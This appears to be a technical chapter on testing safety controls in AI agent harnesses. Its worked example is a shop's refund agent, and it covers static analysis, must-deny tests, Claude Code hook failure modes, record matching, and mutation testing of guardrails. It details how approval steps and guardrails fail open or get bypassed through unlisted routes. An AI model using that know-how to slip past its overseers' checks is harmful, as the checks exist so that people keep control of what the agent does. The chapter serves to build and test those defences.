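Agent Audit's results come from 22 small samples that its developers assembled. Ten of the 42 faults were in MCP settings, which Semgrep's general rules didn't cover. The test shows that rules written for agents find faults that general ones miss, but it is only weak evidence of how well they would work on a large program.

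In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 229 published security faults in the agent program OpenClaw to write ClawAudit's 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries. They then tested these on 217 faults published later. Recall rose from 22% to 67% with Semgrep and from 14% to 75% with CodeQL. However, they counted a fault as found if the analyzer reported anything in a file that the fix changed, so some of the reports they counted may be about something else.

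On OpenClaw's current code, the Semgrep version made 3,473 reports and the CodeQL version 3,756. The researchers checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample were correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all the Semgrep reports would take a developer about 290 hours. Many false alarms occurred because the required check was in a separate helper function that the rule didn't scan. Others occurred because the rules infer from a variable's name whether an outsider controls it.

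Precision also falls because faults are rare in working code. Suppose a rule reports 90% of faulty places and 2% of sound ones. In a test with 50 of each, it makes 45 correct reports and one false report, so its precision is 98%. In a program with 10 faulty places and 9,990 sound ones, it makes nine correct reports and about 200 false ones, so its precision is about 4%. A company should therefore try an analyzer on its own code before letting it block changes.

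Narrow rules did much better than broad ones. Each of the six correct reports came from a different narrow rule, including one for sandboxes that are off by default and one for authorization functions that allow access by default. Both rules target mistakes close to the fail-open ones described earlier. The broad rules that produced the most reports had no correct reports in the sample.

CodeQL found missing authorization checks with 83% recall, compared with 67% for Semgrep, because it could recognize more checks inside helper functions. But 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries didn't finish within four hours each on OpenClaw's 16,433 files, while ClawAudit's simpler queries took seconds to minutes.

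Both versions missed many of the faults caused by incomplete lists of forbidden items, finding 37.5% and 50% of them. An analyzer can't tell that a list lacks an entry unless it has a separate policy stating what the list should contain. The same is true of a matcher that omits `reverse_charge`. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest inferring such policies from the rest of the program, then requiring every path to a sensitive operation to pass through a suitable check.

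### What Kubernetes users have learned

Kubernetes users have had configuration analyzers for years. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Rahman, Shamim and colleagues of Kubernetes manifests, the files that describe what should run in a cluster. The researchers studied more than 2,000 manifests from 92 open-source repositories and built an analyzer, SLI-KUBE, to count each kind of mistake.

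*The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024) cites research on open-source manifests in which unencrypted web connections made up 58% of the misconfigurations, passwords and other secrets written into the files 16%, and missing security restrictions 10%. The most common mistakes are among the easiest to recognize in text, so these figures may partly reflect what analyzers can find.

*Inside Job* (2025) supports that suspicion. It examined 287 open-source applications as deployed in a cluster and found 634 network misconfigurations, or about two per application. Existing tools couldn't detect most of them.

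Analyzers can also disagree about the same file. *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts* (2024) compared seven analyzers on 60 popular Helm charts, which are packages of templates for Kubernetes manifests. Even when two analyzers had the same policy, they could apply it to different parts of the chart. For example, one might accept restrictions on incoming traffic alone, while another also required restrictions on outgoing traffic. Most of the tools also raised false alarms, such as a warning about an empty list of storage volumes. A later study by Minna, Blaise and colleagues also found inconsistent results among Helm analyzers.

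Agent developers should expect at least as much disagreement, because they have fewer shared standards for where an approval or a guardrail belongs. Passing one analyzer's rules is good evidence only that the code avoids the mistakes those rules describe.

### Guardrail code written by models

A developer who finds a missing check may ask a language model to write it. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which models write small programs to detect unsafe actions, then store and reuse them. On average, more than 20% of the new programs from two of the models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, had vulnerabilities. The rate was 50% for GPT-4o's programs for connected devices.

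EVOLVE has a separate agent that audits each program before reuse. The share of vulnerable guardrails fell from 45% to 8% for DeepSeek on programming tasks and from 16% to 2% for GPT-4o on financial tasks.

A language model judged which programs were vulnerable, using ten categories of software flaw. If the judge and the auditing agent tend to miss the same flaws, the true share of vulnerable programs after auditing is higher than the measured share. But GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably write safer code. A vulnerability also differs from a silent misconfiguration, although Yang and colleagues note that some of the generated programs had incomplete checks.

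General-purpose analyzers may not be much help in reviewing this code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared analyzers' warnings with separate security tests of working programs that models had written. The analyzers missed most of the security problems the tests found. In one benchmark, 81–87% of all the programs were insecure, as were 80–83% of those the analyzers flagged, so picking programs at random would have worked about as well.

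Narrow rules are more promising for machine-written guardrails, as they were for OpenClaw. For example, the shop could reject any guardrail whose error handler does anything other than refuse the call. That rule wouldn't show that the guardrail detects bad refunds, but it would catch a common way that new checks fail open.

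## Configuration testing: proving that a check blocks

Configuration testing means running the software with the settings it will actually use and observing what happens. Static analysis can find a missing check in the files, but it can't show that a check works when the agent runs.

Suppose the shop has a nightly test in which a customer asks for a $40 refund and gets it. The test passes when the approval step works, but also when the step covers the wrong tool or someone has deleted it, because a $40 refund goes through in every case. To tell whether the approval step works, the developer needs to test an action that it should block.

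### Sending an action that the check must refuse

A must-deny test is a harmless action that a working check has to refuse. To test the approval step, the developer could place an order with the shop's own card and then request a refund of $101. If the approval step works, the run pauses, which counts as a refusal here. If it doesn't, the $101 goes back to the shop's card. The order has to be real because `issue_refund` would presumably reject a made-up order number, and the developer might think the approval step had refused it.

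Toyoda and colleagues use a must-deny test as a readiness gate in guardscope. Before each measurement, guardscope sends an action that the loaded policy must deny. The measurement begins only after the enforcement point has refused the action and the denial has appeared in the collected log. Without this gate, guardscope could start before the control was ready and wrongly report that actions had bypassed it.

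A test needs both a refusal and a log entry to show that the check blocked the action. Without the log entry, the refusal may have come from a firewall or from the tool itself. If the violation is logged but the action isn't refused, the check may be running too late to stop it.

The shop could use a similar gate each time its agent starts:

```python
def start_agent():
    test = call_tool("issue_refund", order=TEST_ORDER, amount=101)
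    if test.paid or not log_has_denial(test.id, reason="needs approval"):
        raise SystemExit("The approval step is not working")

    test = call_tool("issue_refund", order=TEST_ORDER, amount=1)
    if not test.paid:
        raise SystemExit("The agent cannot issue small refunds")

    accept_customers()
```

The $1 refund is needed because a check that refuses everything would pass the first test. The code sends its requests through the harness's normal tool dispatcher without involving the model, because a model asked for a $101 refund might decline or choose another tool, and the missing payment would look like a pass.

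This gate tests only one route to a refund. The payments server, the fallback client, `close_complaint` and the recall job each need their own must-deny test. The approval step shouldn't have a special rule for the test order, or the test will show only that the rule works.

### Leaving out the hook's script

Anthropic describes a test of whether a Claude Code hook fails closed. The developer sets up a hook to run a script, `check-command.js`, before each shell command, with `onFailure` set to `"block"`, but does not create the script. The developer then asks Claude to run a harmless command such as `ls`. Claude Code should block it and show an error that gives `onFailure` as the reason. Without that setting, `ls` runs even though the script is missing.

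This test can also reveal a matcher that doesn't cover the shell tool or a settings file that didn't load, because `ls` would run in those cases too. It can't show whether the script will recognize a dangerous command, since the script hasn't been written yet.

A second test from Anthropic covers a hook that runs a policy check and then uploads metrics. The developer makes the policy script refuse with exit code 2 and triggers any tool call that the hook matches. If the call goes ahead, the refusal did not reach the harness. After both tests, the developer still has to restore the real script and request an action that the script should refuse, such as the forced deletion of an empty temporary folder.

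The developer should read the error message each time. On Windows without Git Bash, a broken hook can block `ls` even if `onFailure` is missing, but the error is then that Claude Code couldn't find Git Bash. Someone who noticed only that `ls` didn't run would think `onFailure` was set.

### Testing the rule and testing the connection

A policy unit test calls the function that makes the decision and nothing else. It needs no agent or network and takes milliseconds, so a developer can afford to test awkward cases:

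```python
def test_refund_policy():
    assert decide("issue_refund", {"amount": 100}) == "allow"
    assert decide("issue_refund", {"amount": 100.01}) == "ask"
    assert decide("issue_refund", {"amount": "250"}) == "refuse"
    assert decide("issue_refund", {}) == "refuse"
    assert decide("reverse_charge", {"amount": 5}) == "refuse"
```

The first two lines test both sides of the $100 limit. The others cover an amount sent as text, a missing amount and a tool with no rule.

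All five tests would pass even if the hook that calls `decide` had the matcher `mcp__payments`, which matches no tool. They call the function directly, so they don't check whether the harness calls it. The shop therefore needs unit tests to check the rule and at least one must-deny test on each route to check that the harness calls `decide`.

### Matching payments with decisions

Record matching can find routes that the developer has forgotten. It compares the actions that took effect with the decisions in the check's log, and someone has to explain every action that has no matching decision.

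The record of effects should come from outside the system under test, as it does with guardscope's kernel sensor. Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's own log only as a set of claims, and when guardscope runs without the sensor, it labels the results unverified. The shop can use the payment provider's statement. Here are ten invented refunds:

| Refund | Decision log | Provider's statement | Result |
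|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40, allowed | $40 | Match |
| 2 | $250, approved | $250 | Match |
| 3 | $180, refused | No payment | Match |
| 4 | No entry | $25 | Finding |
| 5 | $50, allowed | $250 | Finding |
| 6 | $120, refused | $120 | Finding |
| 7 | No entry | $150 | Finding |
| 8 | $30, allowed | $30 | Match |
| 9 | $300, approved | No payment | Finding |
| 10 | $90, allowed | $90 | Match |

Each log has eight entries, so comparing the totals would not reveal any discrepancy. Refund 4 went through the fallback client and refund 7 through `close_complaint`. Refund 4 was for $25, which the approval step would have allowed, but it is still a finding because the next refund on that route could be $400. In refund 5, the faulty-goods wrapper raised the amount after the approval step had read it.

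Refund 6 is the most worrying because the log records a refusal but the customer still got the money. guardscope checks for this fault by confirming that each denied action left no trace in the kernel's record. Refund 9 may only be a late payment.

guardscope matches most records by an identifier that travels with the tool call and that the control copies into its log. An action that never reaches the control has no log entry to match, so guardscope identifies it by its target, such as a particular file. The shop could match by order number, but it would also need the amount and time if an order had two refunds.

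Record matching works on real traffic, but it finds a bad refund only after the money has gone. It also raises false alarms when staff issue refunds by hand on the provider's website, because those refunds have no entry in the decision log. The shop should log manual refunds too, because filtering out unmatched refunds would also hide the bad ones that record matching is meant to find.

### How many tests are enough

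Some faults make a harness skip a check only occasionally. If it skips the check on a share *p* of calls, the chance that at least one of *n* independent must-deny tests finds the gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the harness skips a check on 2% of calls, 150 tests have a 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one skipped call. If it skips the check on 10% of calls, 29 tests are enough for the same chance. If the check refuses all 150 actions, the developer can be fairly confident that the harness skips it on no more than about 2% of calls, but can't conclude that the harness never skips it.

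The formula assumes that skips happen at random, but skips caused by misconfiguration usually don't. For example, Claude Code ignores a deferral whenever the model makes several calls at once. If that happens on 2% of the shop's calls, 150 tests with one refund each would miss the gap, but a single test with two refunds at once would find it.

Varying the conditions is better than repeating one test. Suppose a developer varies five settings: the route to the payment, the number of refunds in the message, the format of the amount, where the agent runs and the state of the approval database. With four values for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

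Pairwise testing covers every pair of values instead of every combination. Sixteen tests are enough here. In this list, each group of five digits is one test, and each digit gives the value of one setting:

```
11111   12234   13342   14423
21222   22143   23431   24314
31333   32412   33124   34241
41444   42321   43213   44132
```

Five settings with four values each form 10 pairs of settings, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 160. Each test covers 10 combinations, so at least 16 tests are needed, and these 16 cover each combination exactly once. If every test requests more than $100 and nobody approves it, the expected result is always that the shop does not pay.

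Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined. These 16 tests cover only a quarter of the possible triples, and covering all of them takes at least 64. One such fault is the lost network restriction in Claude Desktop, which depends on the application, managed settings and a missing opt-in.

### Breaking the configuration on purpose

A developer can also use mutation testing to check whether the test suite catches misconfigurations. The developer makes one small change to the configuration, runs the whole suite and sees whether any test fails. Each changed version is called a mutant. For safety wrappers, the useful changes are removing a wrapper, moving it or narrowing what it covers. The mutation score is the number of mutants that made a test fail, divided by the number that could have. If swapping two wrappers doesn't change the system's behavior,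 no test can detect the swap, so that mutant is left out of the score.

Suppose the shop has four tests:

- A: a $40 refund succeeds.
- B: a $250 refund pauses for approval.
- C: an abusive message to the triage agent triggers no tool calls.
- D: a card number in a request doesn't reach the log.

| Change to the configuration | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| Remove the approval step | B |
| Move the approval step before the faulty-goods wrapper | None |
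| Raise the approval limit from $100 to $200 | None |
| Remove the abuse check | C |
| Run the abuse check beside the agent | None |
| Attach the abuse check only to the refunds agent | C |
| Remove the redactor | D |
| Log each request before redacting it | D |
| Redact requests but not tool results | None |

The suite catches five of nine mutants, a score of 56%. Test A, the only one in which a permitted action succeeds, catches none. Test C misses the change to the abuse check's timing because it uses a fast stand-in for the guardrail's model.

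Each surviving mutant suggests a new test. The developer could add tests with a $50 refund that the faulty-goods wrapper raises to $250, a $101 refund, a slow stand-in for the guardrail's model, and a tool result that contains a card number. The score would then be 100% for these nine mistakes, though there may be others nobody has tried.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies this method to ten workflows based on OpenAI's Agents SDK. One is an airline's customer service system with a triage agent, an agent for common questions and a seat-booking agent. If a developer removes the rule that forbids the questions agent from changing seats, most customers' requests still work.

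The study used 1,084 mutants to compare several test suites. Each test ran three times, and the majority result counted, because a model can act differently each time. The best of the three ordinary suites, which resembled a developer's quick tests, caught 71.7% of the mutants when judged by changes in which tools and agents took part, but only 55.9% when judged by whether a forbidden tool call occurred. Mutants that removed a restriction were the hardest to detect, and the ordinary suites caught 19–28% of them.

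A fourth suite caught every mutant. It included a test for every agent, permitted tool and handoff, plus a must-deny test for each tool that an agent may not use. Kahani and Bagherzadeh present it as an upper limit, since its tests cover the same parts of the workflow that the mutants change. The ordinary suites caught few of the removed restrictions, but many of the mutants they missed were less dangerous than they sound, because deleting a restriction in this setup didn't by itself let the agent use the tool. These suites would probably still do badly on real missing restrictions, because few of their tests attempted a forbidden action.

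The tests developers write for their harnesses seem to be weak too. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool call and chooses which function to run. On average, existing tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the mutants (versions of the code with deliberately introduced bugs). The scores ranged from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

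These were general programming mutants, so the 34% isn't a score for safety wrappers. Code that guards tool calls and policies generally had better test coverage than code that coordinates agents, perhaps because its inputs and outcomes are easier to specify. Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that writes tests for harnesses. It found 122 bugs in current versions, 88 of them previously unknown. It found only 43 of 250 past bugs, though the best existing tool found two.

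Mutation testing can also reveal a gap in a verifier. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that turns written access rules into a formal policy and then checks the result. Its developers damaged correct policies in eight ways and found a gap they had unknowingly shipped in their checks.

A test can catch a mutant for the wrong reason. If a mutant's file has a bad checksum, the system may reject it before reaching the rule being tested. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) avoids this by giving each mutant an expected reason for rejection and not counting those that only corrupt a checksum. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) reports a similar test with seven broken copies of one valid scenario. Only the intended validator rejected each copy, and the original still passed. Because the copies were made to match the validators, the test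 shows that each validator can reject a faulty scenario, but not how it handles subtler faults.

### What configuration testing has caught in ordinary software

*Configuration Testing* (2019) proposed testing the exact settings that a company is about to deploy, together with the code that uses them. Ordinary software tests usually run with default settings, so they can pass while the production settings are wrong.

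The best evidence for the idea comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*. They call their tests ctests and generate them from a program's existing tests in three steps:

1. Change the program so that its tests read the settings to be deployed.
2. Run each test and record which settings it uses.
3. Exclude any setting for which the test works only with a particular value. The tool finds most of these by trying up to three other valid values and seeing whether the test fails.

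This produced 7,974 ctests for five open-source cloud systems. The researchers tried the method on real failures from the systems' bug reports and on mistakes they introduced themselves:

| Bad configurations | Tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 64 real failures | Generated automatically | 51 (79.7%) |
| The same 64 failures | Generated, with small manual edits to some | 62 (96.9%) |
| 1,055 introduced mistakes | Generated automatically | 755 (71.6%) |

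A tool that checks only the settings' values could have caught at most 41 of the 64 real failures. It would have missed all 13 failures in which a valid new setting exposed a bug in the code. The ctests caught 11 of those 13.

The 96.9% figure is probably much too optimistic for silent misconfiguration. Of the 62 failures that the ctests caught, 58 made the program raise an error and one made it hang. The tests caught only three by comparing the result with the expected one. An approval step that doesn't run raises no error, so a test has to check that the refund does not go through.

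The 300 missed mistakes support this. In 184 cases, no test triggered the bad setting's effect, and in 42, a test triggered the effect but could not detect it. The other 74 had no visible effect, often because the program corrected the bad value. An agent project with few must-deny tests would probably have many cases where a test triggers the effect but cannot detect it.

Later work has made the method more practical. *Ctest4J* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for writing and running ctests in Java. *ECFuzz Effective Configuration Fuzzing for Large Scale Systems* describes a tool that generates unusual settings and uses quick unit tests to discard those unlikely to cause failures. With 1,000 test cases, it found at least 60 more unexpected failures than each of three earlier tools. These failures were also mostly obvious ones, such as crashes.

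### Comparing permissions before and after a change

The closest match to the shop's problem is a method for testing access rules on websites, described in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025). The method runs a temporary copy of a web application with the old settings and again with the new ones, sends the same requests both times, and lists those whose result changed. An administrator then has to judge only the differences, especially requests that the old settings refused and the new ones allow.

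They tried this on 193 public packages of five web applications, using the official version of each as the old settings. The method found 168 vulnerabilities in 72 packages. One package blocked public access to database files ending in `.sql` but not to a compressed copy ending in `.sql.gz`, which contained administrators' account details. Maintainers had confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities by the time of publication and rejected eight reports. The method also listed 706 changes that looked less dangerous, which people still have to review.

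The choice of requests greatly affected the results. When the researchers changed access rules on copies of five real websites, replaying past requests from the logs revealed between 0% and 80% of the effects of those changes. The 0% came from a company whose log covered only 1.4 days. Trying every combination of user, resource and action revealed all the effects, and took less than ten minutes for four of the sites and 1.2 hours for a part of Wikipedia.

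Past traffic is a poor source of must-deny tests because people mostly request things they are allowed to have. The shop could instead try every combination of agent, payment tool and a few amounts before and after each settings change. With two agents, six tools and four amounts, that is 48 requests each time. If a developer moved the payments server into a plugin, so that the old matcher no longer applied, comparing the results would show that refunds above $100 were newly allowed. Xiang and colleagues point out that the method depends on administrators knowing which users, resources and actions exist, and the shop would likewise need to know which tools exist.

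### Staging, drift and forgotten routes

Developers usually run risky tests in staging, a copy of the system that real customers don't use. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, found that these copies often lack some aspect of the real system, so a test can pass in staging even when production has a fault. In the shop, staging might connect to the payments server directly while production uses the gateway.

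Configuration tests (ctests) can fail correct settings when run outside the environment those settings were written for. Sun and colleagues ran ctests on their own server against settings files from 92 public packages, and 85 values failed. Of these, 76 were correct in their original environment and failed only because the server lacked certain files or addresses, or because the tests came from a newer version of the software. A difference between staging and production can just as easily hide a fault. The safest course is to run a few harmless must-deny tests in production, using a test order that can only send money back to the shop.

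Even a production test shows only how the system behaved when the test ran. *Hardening with Scapolite* (2022), a paper on security settings in large organizations, warns that an operating system upgrade can break a setting or the test for it. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports several sets of configuration changes per second at peak times, far too many to test by hand.

Claude Code normally applies edits to hooks in settings files while a session is running, so the result of a start-up test may be out of date later in the session. Its `ConfigChange` event fires when a settings file changes during a session, and a team could use it to run its must-deny tests again. According to Anthropic, a hook on this event can also block the change, unless the change comes from an organization's managed policy.

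Repeating the tests on a schedule is simpler. If the shop ran them every hour, a lasting fault on a tested route would go unnoticed for about an hour at most. By comparison, the open internet connection at Anthropic's evaluation partner lasted at least 12 weeks.

Running tests more often doesn't help with a route that nobody has listed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh derived both the tests in their perfect suite and the mutants from the workflow's declared agents, tools and handoffs. If a helper function sends money but isn't in that list, no test covers it and no mutant shows that a test is missing. The shop's recall job could go untested for years, but its refunds would appear on the payment provider's statement the first day it ran.
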